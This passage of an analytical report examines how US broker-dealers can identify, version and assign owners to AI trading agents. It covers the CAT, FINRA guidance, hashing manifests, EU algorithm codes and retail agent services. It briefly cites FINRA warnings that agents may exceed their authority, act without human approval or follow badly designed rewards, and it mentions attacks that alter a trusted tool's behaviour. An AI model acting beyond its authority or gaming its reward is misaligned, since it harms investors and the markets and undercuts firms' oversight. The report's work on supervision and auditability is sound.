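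The CAT covers stocks and options, so an agent that trades corporate bonds has no equivalent trail. The May issue of the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) explains that new technical specifications ended the reporting of certain electronic requests for quotes (those that aren't "immediately actionable") in April 2026, after the SEC granted a permanent exemption. Even for options, then, if an agent asks several dealers for prices before it trades, the CAT may omit those requests and contain only the activity that followed.

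### Clocks and timestamps

The CAT can put events from different firms in order only if the firms' clocks agree. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 required broker-dealers to keep their clocks for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of the US government's atomic clock and to report times in milliseconds or finer units. The tolerance for manual orders was one second. Even for electronic orders, the clocks of two compliant firms can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone can't show which of two very close events came first. The daisy chain can show this when both events belong to the same order.

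These duties apply to the clocks that firms use to time reportable events, so they may not cover a server that runs an AI model but never sends orders itself. If that server's clock is two seconds fast, it will log the supplier report at 11:00:03 when the true time is 11:00:01. If the order went out at 11:00:02, the records will make it look as if Seller-07 sold before it read the news. A firm can easily prevent this by setting the agent's logs to the same time source as its order system.

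### A field for the algorithm or agent

In its overview of the CAT, the SEC describes identifiers for orders and customers but none for the algorithm or agent behind an order. The complete list of fields is in the CAT's technical specifications for industry members (reporting broker-dealers). The July issue of the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) lists version 4.2.0r1 of these specifications, dated June 26. Before designing its own record, a firm should check that version for a code that marks an order as algorithmic, which could be worth reusing. Such a code couldn't distinguish version 3.2 of Seller-07 from version 3.3 unless it also included an identifier for the system.

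Data volume is one reason to keep that identifier inside the firm. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to the SEC's concept release. A 20-character code on every event would add about 3 million gigabytes a year before compression. The actual increase would be much smaller because most events don't come from autonomous systems, but the CAT's cost is already a concern. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $55.8 million a year, and the 2025 budget was over $248 million. A series of cuts reduced the 2026 budget to roughly $156 million.

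### Customer names leave the CAT

The CAT now collects less information about people. On January 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) approved an amendment that made earlier exemptions permanent. Those exemptions had let the CAT stop collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and later the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US. The amendment also lets the exchanges and FINRA delete the historical data and drop the same details for foreign individuals, companies and authorized traders.

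The last group matters most here because the name of a person authorized to trade for an account is part of the answer to Li's second question, under whose authority the system acted. A regulator who wants that name must now get it from the firm.

For completed trades, regulators can use electronic blue sheets, a request system from the 1980s that returns the customer's name and address and the registered representative's number. Blue sheets don't include unexecuted orders, changes or cancellations, so a regulator investigating a burst of cancelled orders would have to find the CCID in the CAT and then send the firm a manual request for the name.

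Firms shouldn't treat the change as permission to delete their own copies. FINRA CAT's *CAT Alert 2026-01* (2026) explains how to stop reporting the details but states that it doesn't address duties to collect and keep them under other rules. Rule 17a-3 still requires firms to record the name and address of each account's beneficial owner.

### What the SEC plans for the CAT

The SEC published the concept release in the Federal Register on April 20, 2026, as part of a comprehensive review. The SEC asked whether regulators still need the CAT, which features they could do without, and whether a different audit trail should replace it. Industry groups had complained for years about the CAT's cost and about the exchanges and FINRA owning the system and making the decisions.

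The SEC chose to keep the database and take control of it. On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed a new Rule 17a-26, under which broker-dealers would report "substantially the same information" as they do now, but to the SEC or a company it designates. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, firms could probably keep the present format and technical specifications, and the requirements on clocks and timestamps would carry over. Firms would also need written procedures for correcting reporting errors, and would have to review those procedures at least once a year.

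Comments are due by January 25, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). In an earlier statement carried by Markets Media, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the transition would probably not finish until late 2027. A firm planning its records for the next year or two should therefore assume that the CAT will look much as it does today. Anyone who wants an agent identifier in the CAT could still ask for one in response to the proposal, but the request looks unpromising because the plan is built on keeping the same data.

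### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, comes closer to Li's questions than either set of order records. It warns that agents may exceed their authority or act without a person's approval, and that their reasoning over many steps may be hard to trace. They may also mishandle sensitive data or lack the specialized knowledge a task needs. A badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, the firm or the market. Agents also share the familiar faults of generative AI, such as made-up facts and bias.

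Ruppert repeated the list in January 2026 and added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced trader, for example, knows not to sell 30,000 shares just before a company announces its results, even if nobody has written that down. An agent's limits have to state such rules explicitly, so its record will need to be longer than the instructions a firm would give a person.

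For monitoring, FINRA suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs for "accountability and troubleshooting", track which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly for errors and bias. Firms that use agents might also consider how to monitor the systems and data an agent can reach, and where a person should oversee the agent.

If Seller-07 relies on a language model, these logs would fill much of the gap in the order records. The prompt at eleven o'clock would probably contain the supplier report, and the output would show the decision to sell faster. The logs may still omit events outside the model, such as a failed data feed or a separate program's choice of venue. They would not help with a smart order router that uses a learned venue ranker, because it has no prompts. FINRA's suggestions also concern generative AI, not routers of this kind.

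None of this is compulsory. FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" its suggestions, and Ruppert's post carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. A firm that doesn't store prompts still has to supervise the system, and will have less evidence that it did so.

A firm that keeps logs of its agent's decisions should include its own order identifier in them. That identifier already appears in the firm's CAT reports, and the firm can add it to the order memorandum. Without it, an examiner would have to match the agent's decisions to its orders by time and size, which is slow and unreliable when the system sends several similar orders in the same second.

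### The five questions against the rules

The table compares Li's five questions with these records and with the two rules that govern controls and supervision. "Required" means the rule calls for the item, "implied" means a firm could hardly comply without it, and "missing" means the rule does not provide for it. FINRA's guidance can recommend an item but cannot require it.

| Question | Rule 17a-3 | CAT | Market Access Rule | Supervision (Rule 3110) | FINRA's AI guidance |
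|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What system acted? | Missing | Missing from the SEC's overview; check the specifications | Missing | Implied | Suggested: model version and dates of use |
| Under whose authority? | Required: the account and any responsible associated person. Missing: the system's owner | Required: the firm and a coded customer. Missing: names | Implied: the firm with market access | Implied: a supervisor | Suggested: human oversight |
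| With what authority? | Required: a mark for discretion. Missing: the system's limits | Missing | Required: credit or capital, price and size limits. Missing: limits on tactics | Implied | Suggested: guardrails |
| On what information and state? | Missing | Required: market quotes and trades. Missing: what the system received | Missing | Implied at most | Suggested: prompt and output logs |
| How could the firm contain it? | Missing, apart from the cancellations that result | Missing, apart from the cancellations that result | Required: blocking bad orders. Implied: a way to stop the system | Implied | Suggested: controls that restrict the agent |

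## Giving each system an identifier that lasts

Rule 17a-3 has no field for the software behind an order, and the SEC's overview of the CAT mentions none, so a firm has to assign identifiers to its systems itself. Li's persistent identifier could refer to an agent, a workflow, a model or a software version. If a firm identified systems by model, Seller-07 and Fund buyer would share an identifier if they ran on the same model, although they do entirely different jobs. A system updated weekly would get 52 identifiers a year if the firm used the software version instead.

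### What the code names

An identifier is most useful when it covers the whole workflow between the instruction a system receives and the order it sends, including the model, the prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the surrounding code and the settings. The firm can then replace any of these parts and keep the identifier, much as a trader keeps the same employee number after retraining.

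The system code stays the same for the system's whole life, and a separate version code changes whenever a part changes. An examiner needs the version code to learn which prompt Seller-07 was running when it sold 30,000 shares at eleven o'clock. With the system code, anyone can easily add up Seller-07's trading for the year, and a supervisor can stop the system without first finding out which version is live.

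A system needs a new code when its purpose or basic authority changes. Seller-07, for example, may only sell, so if the firm lets it buy, the firm should retire that code and issue another. A change to a number, such as a lower cap on order size, needs only a new version. The firm should never reuse a retired code, because a search for the old system's orders would then also return the newer system's. The code also shouldn't contain facts that may change, such as the desk's name or the model's supplier. Those belong in the firm's register of systems, where staff can update them.

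When several copies of a system run at once, each also needs a copy number. Two copies of version 3.2 may behave differently if one has lost its price feed.

### Attaching the codes to orders

Both codes should accompany every message that creates, changes or cancels an order, because the same system or version may not be responsible for all of them. For example, a firm might replace version 3.2 of Seller-07 with version 3.3 while one of the system's orders is resting at an exchange, so version 3.3 could change or cancel an order that version 3.2 created.

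| Time | Event | Who acted | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | New order to sell 2,000 XYZ at $9.96 | Seller-07 | 3.2 |
| 14:25 | Price lowered to $9.94 | Seller-07 | 3.3 |
| 14:31 | Order cancelled | The desk's supervisor | None |

If the firm recorded the codes only for the new order, its records would attribute the price cut to the wrong version and the cancellation to software. Li's identifier covers systems that generated or materially modified an order. A firm should also cover systems that cancel orders, since a burst of cancellations can be a sign of manipulation.

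The agent shouldn't write its own identifying codes into the order, because a language model can get them wrong. The order gateway, which passes the firm's orders to the market, can add the system code based on the system's login. For the version code, the firm's deployment software registers each new version before starting it. The gateway refuses orders from any unregistered version, so the register includes every version that trades.

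If the old version sends a message just before the firm switches versions, the gateway can receive it after the switch and attach the new version's code. The firm can avoid this by giving each version its own gateway session and letting the old version's session finish its outstanding messages. It can then record the codes alongside its order identifier, which already links the order to its CAT reports.

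### Which changes are material

Every change should produce a new version code, but only a material change should need new approval before the system trades again. A change is material if it could lead the system to send an order that the last approved version would not have sent in the same situation. Version 3.2 can become 3.3 after a minor change and 4.0 after a material one.

An engineer can often apply this test to a fixed formula by reading it. Reading isn't enough for a prompt edit, because nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do when "sell steadily" becomes "sell promptly". The firm can instead replay, say, 200 recorded market situations through both versions and compare the orders. It should first run the approved version twice, since a language model may produce different orders from the same input. If those two runs differ in 6 situations, the edit is probably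 minor if the edited version differs from the approved one in 7, but material if it differs in 40.

The comparison should always be with the last approved version, not last week's. Otherwise, twenty small edits could each pass and together produce a system that nobody had approved, the gradual drift ESMA warns about. An edit to the instructions on trading halts will appear harmless in replay if none of the 200 situations includes a halt. Edits to limits, permitted instruments or reasons to stop should therefore count as material regardless of the replay results.

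**A new tool** is a material change even if the system never uses it in testing, because it increases what the system can do. Existing tools can change too. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe attacks that change a tool's behavior after a firm has come to trust it. They also report a more ordinary failure in their own system, which checked the identities of applicants for consumer credit. An outdated policy in its document store led it to demand verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit, not a security test, found the problem. A trading agent could similarly fail by consulting an old list of restricted stocks. The version should therefore cover every document that the system treats as an instruction. A news report is an input to one decision, so it belongs in the record of that decision instead.

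A model provider may update its model without telling the firm or changing any of the firm's files. If the provider offers dated versions that it promises not to change, the firm should use one, and it should store any model name the provider returns with each answer. The firm can also run a fixed test every morning. Suppose Seller-07 usually speeds up its selling in about 4 of 50 test situations and one day does so in 15. That is far more than chance would explain, so the firm should stop the system, open a new version and mark all orders since the last normal test as "version uncertain". A rise from 4 to 6 would look like ordinary variation, so the test will miss updates with small effects. A contract requiring the provider to give notice of updates would reveal some of these.

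An agent's accumulated memory changes too often for every note to create a new version of the system. The firm can instead save the memory at each market close under a separate code, so the record shows what the memory contained when the system started the next day. A note such as "XYZ fell quickly after supplier news" is an observation, but "sell early after supplier news" works as an instruction and should go through the same replay as a prompt edit, even though the agent wrote it. The two are hard to separate because a model may act on the observation in the same way. A cautious firm could erase the memory every night, but it would lose whatever the system had learned.

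**Sub-agents created at run time** may exist for less than a minute, so no one can register each of them in advance. Seller-07 might start one to read the supplier report and another to compare venues. The firm can approve a template that fixes which tools these sub-agents may use, then derive each one's code from its parent's, as in Seller-07/3.2/0412. If the parent writes the sub-agent's instructions, the firm should store them under that code. A sub-agent with a permission its parent lacks counts as a new system, and the gateway should refuse its orders until the firm has registered it. Guda and colleagues found that when one agent delegates retrieval to another, the audit trail no longer shows clearly which of them made the decision. A derived code at least shows which agent started the sub-agent.

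### Twelve systems, 624 versions

A firm with 12 systems that changes each system's prompt once a week will create 12 × 52 = 624 versions a year. Staff would soon fall behind if they had to describe each version by hand, but software can automate most of this task using hashes.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For each system, the deployment software hashes every component and lists the hashes in a file called a manifest. It then hashes the manifest, which gives one hash for the whole configuration. If the system's register already contains that hash, the software reuses the existing version number. If not, it assigns the next number and stores the components that have changed.

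Suppose each of the 12 systems has eight components. Saving every configuration in full would add 4,992 files a year. With hashes, the firm stores the original components once, then adds 624 new prompts and 624 manifests over the year. At 20 kilobytes per prompt and 2 per manifest, these take up about 14 megabytes. If one edit in ten is material, the firm also has to approve about 62 edits a year, slightly more than one a week across all the systems. When the firm withdraws a bad prompt and restores the previous one, the fingerprint matches the earlier version, so the register shows a return to a known configuration.

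Orders can carry the version number or the first 12 characters of the hash. Over ten years the firm would create 6,240 versions, and the chance that any two would share their first 12 characters is about one in 14 million. With eight characters it would be about one in 220, which is uncomfortably high for a record that may serve as evidence.

A hash can't show whether a change matters. Adding a space to a prompt changes the hash, but an unannounced update to a model on someone else's servers doesn't. The firm also has to leave out of the hash anything that changes at every start, such as a temporary password or the time, or each restart will look like a new version.

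### Two Sigma and the settings outside the code

The manifest has to include numerical settings, even when they are stored separately from the program. The SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma shows how much damage changing them can do. Two Sigma is an investment adviser, so the order did not apply the broker-dealer rules, but a trading desk could have the same weakness.

According to the order, many employees could edit a database of settings for Two Sigma's investment models. Staff had recognized the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Without admitting or denying the allegations, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected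 funds and accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former model developer. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu manipulated the models to collect millions of dollars in pay.

A version code based only on the program could have stayed the same while the settings changed. A hash that included the settings would have changed at the first edit, and a gateway like the one above would have blocked the altered model until someone registered it. This check works only if the person who edits the settings cannot also register the version. A better record alone might not have prevented the loss, because Two Sigma had known about the weakness for years without fixing it.

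### The EU's two algorithm fields

Investment firms in the EU have had to identify algorithms in their trade reports since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) provides separate fields for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and for the one that determined how to execute it. The stated reason is that either may be responsible for market abuse.

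The firm assigns the code, which must be unique for each "set of code or trading strategy", whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades. The firm must use the code consistently for the algorithm or version it identifies. The code must also be unique over time, so a firm can't reuse a retired algorithm's code for a new one.

Under these rules, the XYZ sale would have Seller-07's code in the execution field and nothing in the investment field, because the fund decided to sell. If the firm managed the account at its own discretion, one agent might choose the sale and another carry it out, and each agent's code would go in its own field. But each field holds only one code, so a chain of five agents would appear as two codes at most. When several algorithms, or a person and an algorithm, share the execution, the firm reports whichever is primarily responsible under criteria it has set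 in advance.

The regulation is vague about versions, so a firm could probably keep one code for a strategy while its software changed, or issue a code for every version. A companion regulation, 2017/589, which the UK reproduces in *General Organisational Requirements*, partly makes up for this by requiring firms to record when each material software change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An examiner can compare the time of an order with this log to find the version, provided that only one version was running.

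Trade reports also leave out orders that never trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires trading venues to keep the same two codes for every order, along with its changes and cancellations, and to give them to regulators on request. An algorithm's code may have up to 50 characters, enough for a system code, a version number and a shortened hash.

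The codes work less well when an algorithm belongs to someone else. ESMA (2020) explains that a firm using another firm's algorithm must not report that firm's code. It must report whichever of its own people or algorithms is responsible for using it. If ten firms use one vendor's algorithm, regulators will see ten unrelated codes. A customer's own agent would not appear in the investment field, because the decision is made outside the firm.

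Both regulations remain in force. ESMA consulted on amending them in October 2024, but its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposed no changes, pending a wider review of financial reporting. The report from that review, *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), came out in July and lists optional fields that national regulators should stop treating as a priority. The list includes the short-selling indicator but neither algorithm field. ESMA also wants to replace three separate reporting regimes with one, which would happen in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. The templates for that system don't exist yet, so it isn't known whether the algorithm fields will be kept in the long term.

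The EU has extended the idea to crypto-assets. A 2025 regulation requires crypto-asset firms to record the algorithm that determined how a transaction was executed (Official Journal of the European Union, *Identification of a person or computer algorithm determining conditions*, 2025).

### Operator codes at CME and exchange-issued codes in India

CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, requires an operator ID under its Rule 576 for whoever enters orders on its Globex platform. The ID is often called a Tag 50, after its field in the order message. For an automated system, the ID represents the person or team that operates it. A separate field marks each order as manual or automated. CME can therefore find someone to call when a system causes problems, but changing the system's model or prompt would not by itself change the ID.

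India's system identifies the algorithm, using an identifier that the exchange issues. A circular of February 4, 2025 from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, covers retail investors who trade by algorithm. Brokers must obtain the exchange's approval for an algorithm, and its orders must carry its unique identifier. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. Slower automated orders carry a generic identifier. SEBI postponed the start date of August 1, 2025 more than once and finally set April 1, 2026 for all brokers.

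The generic code works poorly for agents because a slow agent with a free choice of stocks would share its code with a simple monthly purchase program. India is stricter about changes to "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user can't see, and requires providers to register them again when that logic changes. This approach suits software that changes rarely. If each weekly prompt edit counted as a change of logic, the firm with 12 systems would need 624 new registrations a year.

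| | Who assigns the code | Who sees it | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The investment firm | The firm, the venue and regulators | The algorithm or strategy, and sometimes the version |
| CME | The firm, under the exchange's rules | The firm and the exchange | The person or team operating the system |
| India | The exchange | The broker and the exchange | The registered algorithm, or a generic group of slower ones |
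| Li's proposal | The firm | The firm, and regulators on request | The agent, workflow, model or material version |

### Internal codes or tags in the order message

Li would not require firms to put the identifier in the order message. The main argument for doing so is that the exchange would have its own record of the code, so the firm couldn't blame another system by secretly changing its records. A regulator could also collect all of a system's orders without first asking the firm for them.

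European practice shows that an order can carry an identifying tag. KodiHQ's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, a software vendor's documentation, describes orders with separate codes for the investment and execution decisions. A qualifier beside the execution code shows whether it belongs to an algorithm (22) or a person (24), and a short code stands in for a trader's national identity number. The tag doesn't have to be public, since EU rules require venues to supply the algorithm codes to regulators, not to other traders.

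Private tags still have drawbacks. Every broker and venue on an order's route would have to accept the new field and pass it on unchanged. If the data leaked, a competitor could group one system's orders and work out its strategy. The regulator would still need the firm's register to learn what "Seller-07, version 3.2" was. If each broker invented its own code, tags would also do little to reveal that the same agent was running at several brokers. India's exchange-issued codes are better suited to that, but a US firm can help by recording the provider's own product name and version beside its internal code.

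For now, an internal code is the better choice for a US broker-dealer, because it can change every week and needs no one else's agreement. The firm can still prepare for a future tag by using only letters and digits, staying under 50 characters and keeping confidential information out of the code.

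## Naming who answers for each system

An identifier such as Seller-07 leads an examiner to software, which can't take responsibility for a bad trade. Order records already cover two of the links Li proposes, the legal entity and the account, so most of the extra work is naming the business owner and the supervisor.

The business owner decides what the system is for and whether it should keep trading. The supervisor checks that it follows the law and the firm's rules, and must have the power to stop it. These should be different people, because an owner whose bonus depends on the system's results is a poor judge of its faults. The engineer who maintains the software usually holds neither role, since knowing that a program works doesn't qualify someone to decide whether the firm should take the risk.

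### An ownership entry for Seller-07

The people in this example are fictional.

| Link | Entry | In force from | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The broker-dealer that runs the execution desk | March 2, 2026 | None |
| Accounts | Clients that have agreed to automated execution, including the fund | March 2, 2026 | None |
| Business owner | Helen Marsh, head of the execution desk | March 2, 2026 | Tom Baird, for up to five business days |
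| Supervisor | Anita Rao, registered principal | March 2, 2026 | Luis Ortega, registered principal |
| Lead designer | Karl Jensen, registered securities trader | March 2, 2026 | Mei Sato, registered securities trader |
| Sign-off | Marsh and Rao, for version 3.0 | February 27, 2026 | None |

In a large group, even identifying the responsible legal entity takes some care. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for customers who connect an AI agent, lists one company for brokerage, another for clearing and a third for crypto. The crypto company isn't a broker-dealer. If an agent sells a customer's shares and buys bitcoin with the proceeds, the entry needs to show which company is responsible for the sale and which for the purchase.

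Each line in the register needs two dates, the day the change took effect and the day someone entered it. Suppose a new supervisor takes over on June 1 but nobody updates the entry until June 9. An examiner asking about June 4 should get the new supervisor's name and see that the register was out of date that day. With only one date, a firm could fill in a missing name after an incident without leaving any sign of it.

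A deputy needs the same qualifications and the same power to stop the system as the person they replace. Baird's cover is limited to five days because temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. Handoffs between shifts happen far more often and need a separate log.

Sign-off means a named person has accepted a particular version for a particular purpose. Marsh and Rao's signatures on version 3.0 remain valid until the next material change. A committee can also review the version, but it makes a poor owner because the firm can't reach it quickly when a problem occurs overnight.

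### What the supervision rule already requires

FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to record some of the information in this entry. A firm must designate a registered principal (a manager who has qualified to supervise) for each type of securities business it conducts. It must assign each registered person to a supervisor and put its supervisory procedures in writing. It must also keep a record of its supervisors' names and the dates of their designation for at least three years. With limited exceptions, supervisors can't oversee their own activities or report to someone they supervise.

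The rule assigns supervisors to people, offices and lines of business. Since Seller-07 is none of these, a firm could name one principal for "electronic trading" and never tell that person that Seller-07 exists. The firm would have named a supervisor, but its supervisory system might still fail the rule's main test, which is whether that system is reasonably designed to achieve compliance. An entry for each trading system makes that test easier to apply. It can also count against the firm, for example by showing that one principal is responsible for 40 trading systems.

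Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a Bloomberg conference that each firm should have accountable people looking at its models and their results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He expected this to matter more as agents become more autonomous. His remarks support naming an owner but don't create a duty to name one.

### When a model writes the strategy

FINRA Rule 1220 also requires an employee or other associated person to register as a securities trader if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy. Anyone responsible for the day-to-day supervision or direction of that work must register too. They all have to pass an exam that covers trading rules, because a developer who doesn't know the rules can easily write software that breaks them.

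In a conventional team, the lead developer who turns the head trader's aims into a strategy has to register, and so does the head trader if they direct the work. A junior programmer who writes part of the code usually doesn't. A language model can do the lead developer's job but can't register. Suppose a trader asks a model for a better way to sell thinly traded shares, the model writes the strategy, and an engineer installs it without changing a line. The trader and the engineer could each say that the model designed it.

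The rule is better read as requiring the trader to register. It covers whoever is *responsible* for the design, including a lead developer who delegates all the coding to juniors. The trader also directed the work, and doing that day to day is enough by itself to require registration. Exempting a person who writes one sentence and accepts the result, on the argument that they neither designed nor directed anything, would let a firm avoid registration by using less human judgment, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose.

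Registration doesn't ensure that the trader understands what the model wrote. A firm can ask the named designer to explain in writing how the strategy chooses orders, what could make it fail and which alternatives they rejected. If they can't, they didn't really design the strategy, and the firm shouldn't release it.

A product manager who rewords a prompt may have significantly modified the strategy without touching the code, so prompt edits need the same treatment as code changes. The simplest control is to require the lead designer's approval for any material version, whoever proposed the change. If an agent rewrites its strategy every night, a registered person would need to review each rewrite, or at least set the limits within which the agent can make changes without review.

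The registration rule covers strategies for stocks, preferred shares and convertible bonds. An agent that trades ordinary corporate bonds can therefore have an unregistered designer. The rule also applies only to a firm's associated persons. If a broker-dealer buys a finished algorithm from a vendor and doesn't modify it, the algorithm may have no registered designer, although the broker-dealer still has to supervise its use.

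### The firm's own system, a vendor's system and a customer's agent

The right names depend on who supplies the system and who chooses to use it.

| | Firm's own system | Vendor's system run by the firm | Customer-connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the strategy | The firm | The firm, from what the vendor offers | The customer |
| Business owner | Head of the desk that uses it | Head of the desk that uses it | A manager who owns the agent channel |
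| Who can change the model or prompt | The firm's staff, and its model provider | Vendor, and sometimes the firm | The customer or the agent's provider |
| Supervisor | The desk's registered principal | The desk's registered principal | The principal for the channel |
| Extra name to record | Lead designer | A vendor contact with authority to act | The customer and the agent's provider |

The named owner of a vendor's system should be someone at the firm, though firms are tempted to name the vendor. The vendor may know far more about the software, but the firm decided to use it on clients' orders. FINRA has long told firms that they remain responsible for complying with the rules when they outsource a function. The contract should therefore give the owner what the job requires, including notice of changes, access to logs and a contact who answers during trading hours.

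A customer-connected agent needs two entries. In the first, the firm names the manager and supervisor who answer for the channel through which outside agents trade. In the second, which is specific to each connection, it identifies the customer, the agent and the authority the customer gave the agent. The firm needs the connection entry to tell one faulty agent from thousands of others, and the channel entry so that someone at the firm is responsible for noticing when 500 agents fail together.

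### The retail services of 2026

Retail brokers opened these channels within a few months of each other. According to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Public introduced its Agents on March 31, followed by Robinhood on May 27, Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi in late June. The services differ widely in how far they separate an agent from the rest of a customer's money.

An outside agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. It can place trades only in a dedicated account that the customer funds. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes this account as walled off from the main portfolio. According to Robinhood, the agent can still read the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, so a faulty agent can pass on information about shares it can't sell.

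Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* makes customers responsible for the trades and states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Customers also assume all risk for any use of their data by the AI provider.

The controls offer customers more than the disclaimer suggests. Customers receive a notice of each trade and can disconnect an agent at any time. Support staff can also compare a customer's instructions with the agent's actions, though this is easier for some agents than others. An MCP connection normally sends the broker the agent's requests but not the customer's whole conversation with the agent, so Robinhood may have to get the original instruction from the customer or the AI provider.

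Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) described approval of individual trades as opt-in, but the current product page has approvals on by default. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. A broker should therefore store the approval setting with each order, because the current setting doesn't show whether the customer saw a past trade.

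Finder, a consumer comparison site, reviewed the disclosures of five platforms and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The table combines Finder's findings with Robinhood's terms.

| Service | Where the agent trades | Main control | What the customer answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | A separate account | Trade notices, approvals and disconnection | All agent orders |
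| Public Agents | Inside Public's own brokerage platform | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Suitability of the strategy and accuracy of the instructions |
| SoFi Composer | Not described by Finder | Customer sets rules and can test them on past data | The final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | An isolated sub-account | Customer limits capital, assets and trade size | Their own trading activity |
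| Webull MCP Server | The main brokerage account | No separate sub-account described | Checking orders and monitoring positions |

Webull's arrangement creates the biggest problem for a record because the agent's orders and the customer's own appear in one account. A separate account removes that confusion but doesn't always identify the agent. Some Robinhood customers have several agents compete, according to The Information, and if two of them share an account, the account number won't show which one bought the stock. SoFi's service may need no accountability record if a person could work out every order from the rules the customer approved.

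### Robinhood's in-app agent

Since late September, Robinhood has also offered an agent inside its app. Roberts saw in a demonstration that the customer names the agent and picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Robinhood would find it harder to call this someone else's agent, because its *AI Agent Agreement* describes a "first-party experience" built on an outside company's model. Robinhood supplies the tools, skills and interface, and logs the prompts, outputs, memory and actions. The agreement covers employees who tested the product before release, so the public terms may differ.

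Under the same agreement, employees could create automations that ran as often as every minute and placed one or more trades each time. With approvals switched off, a single automation could run 390 times in a regular 390-minute trading session. Employees accepted responsibility for all of this activity, including any unintended market manipulation.

For an ownership entry, Robinhood's in-app agent belongs between the second and third columns of the table of arrangements. The customer chooses the goal and the model, but Robinhood decides which models are available and which tools they can use. A firm in this position should name a business owner for the agent itself as well as for the channel. Robinhood's older assistant is a simpler case because the customer approves each order. Its terms require the customer to review the price, quantity and fees and then press a final button.

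### What the adoption figures leave out

Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agentic accounts with over $100 million in custody, and later passed 150,000 accounts. The earlier figures average a little over $1,000 per account, but it is unclear from that average whether most customers put in about $1,000 or a few put in far more while the rest left their accounts empty.

Customers can open an account without letting an agent trade. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Roberts reported nearly 30 million transactions a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes that figure as a count of tool queries. A query may only retrieve a price or a balance, so the number of orders remains unknown.

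The figures also don't show how many customers have turned approvals off, how often agents depart from their instructions, or whether the customers make money. Zhu and Cai warn that an order connection shows only that an agent is connected, not that it operates safely or invests well. For a supervisor, the most useful number would be how many accounts trade without approval through each provider's agent, because a single fault could affect all of them.

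### Whether a disclaimer changes the broker's duties

Brokers have a reasonable case for disclaiming supervision of an agent they didn't choose. Customers who direct their own accounts have always relied on friends, newsletters and spreadsheets, and no one expects the broker to supervise those. According to Roberts, Robinhood makes this comparison and holds that hosting agents isn't financial advice. A broker that had to check an outside agent's reasoning would need access to private conversations. Many brokers would probably ban agents instead, and some customers would then give an agent their password, which is worse for everyone.

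A contract with a customer can't cancel duties the law imposes on the broker. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or those of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA. The Market Access Rule applies to an agent's orders as it does to any others, and Rule 3110 applies to the brokerage business, which now includes running an agent channel. Robinhood may truthfully say that it doesn't supervise a customer's agent, but it must still supervise the orders the agent sends. If one provider's agent starts placing manipulative orders from 5,000 accounts, the customers' acceptance of risk doesn't excuse the broker for failing to notice.

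The disclaimer could still matter a lot in a dispute over losses. A customer whose agent bought the wrong stock has agreed that the decision was the customer's own, and the broker can cite that agreement if its own systems worked properly. Finder notes that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage fails, doesn't cover such losses either.

The hardest question is whether the agent's suggestion counts as a recommendation by the broker. If it does, the broker must have a reasonable basis for believing it is in the customer's best interest. The argument that it doesn't count is strong for an outside agent and weaker for one inside the broker's app. FINRA decides whether outside content counts as a firm's own communication by asking whether the firm helped prepare the content or endorsed it. A broker that selects the models and writes their trading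 skills has done some of the preparation, even if the model composes each answer. Robinhood takes the opposite position in the employee agreement, saying that it neither authors nor endorses the agent's responses.

Seven House Democrats asked the SEC in June 2026 how a broker's obligations apply to third-party agents, and Finder had found no public reply when it compared the terms. Until the SEC replies publicly, a broker would be unwise to rely on the disclaimer when designing its records. A broker can name an owner for the channel without conceding that it is liable for every trade, and without a named owner it will struggle to show that it supervised the channel.

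### Whether a developer would have to register

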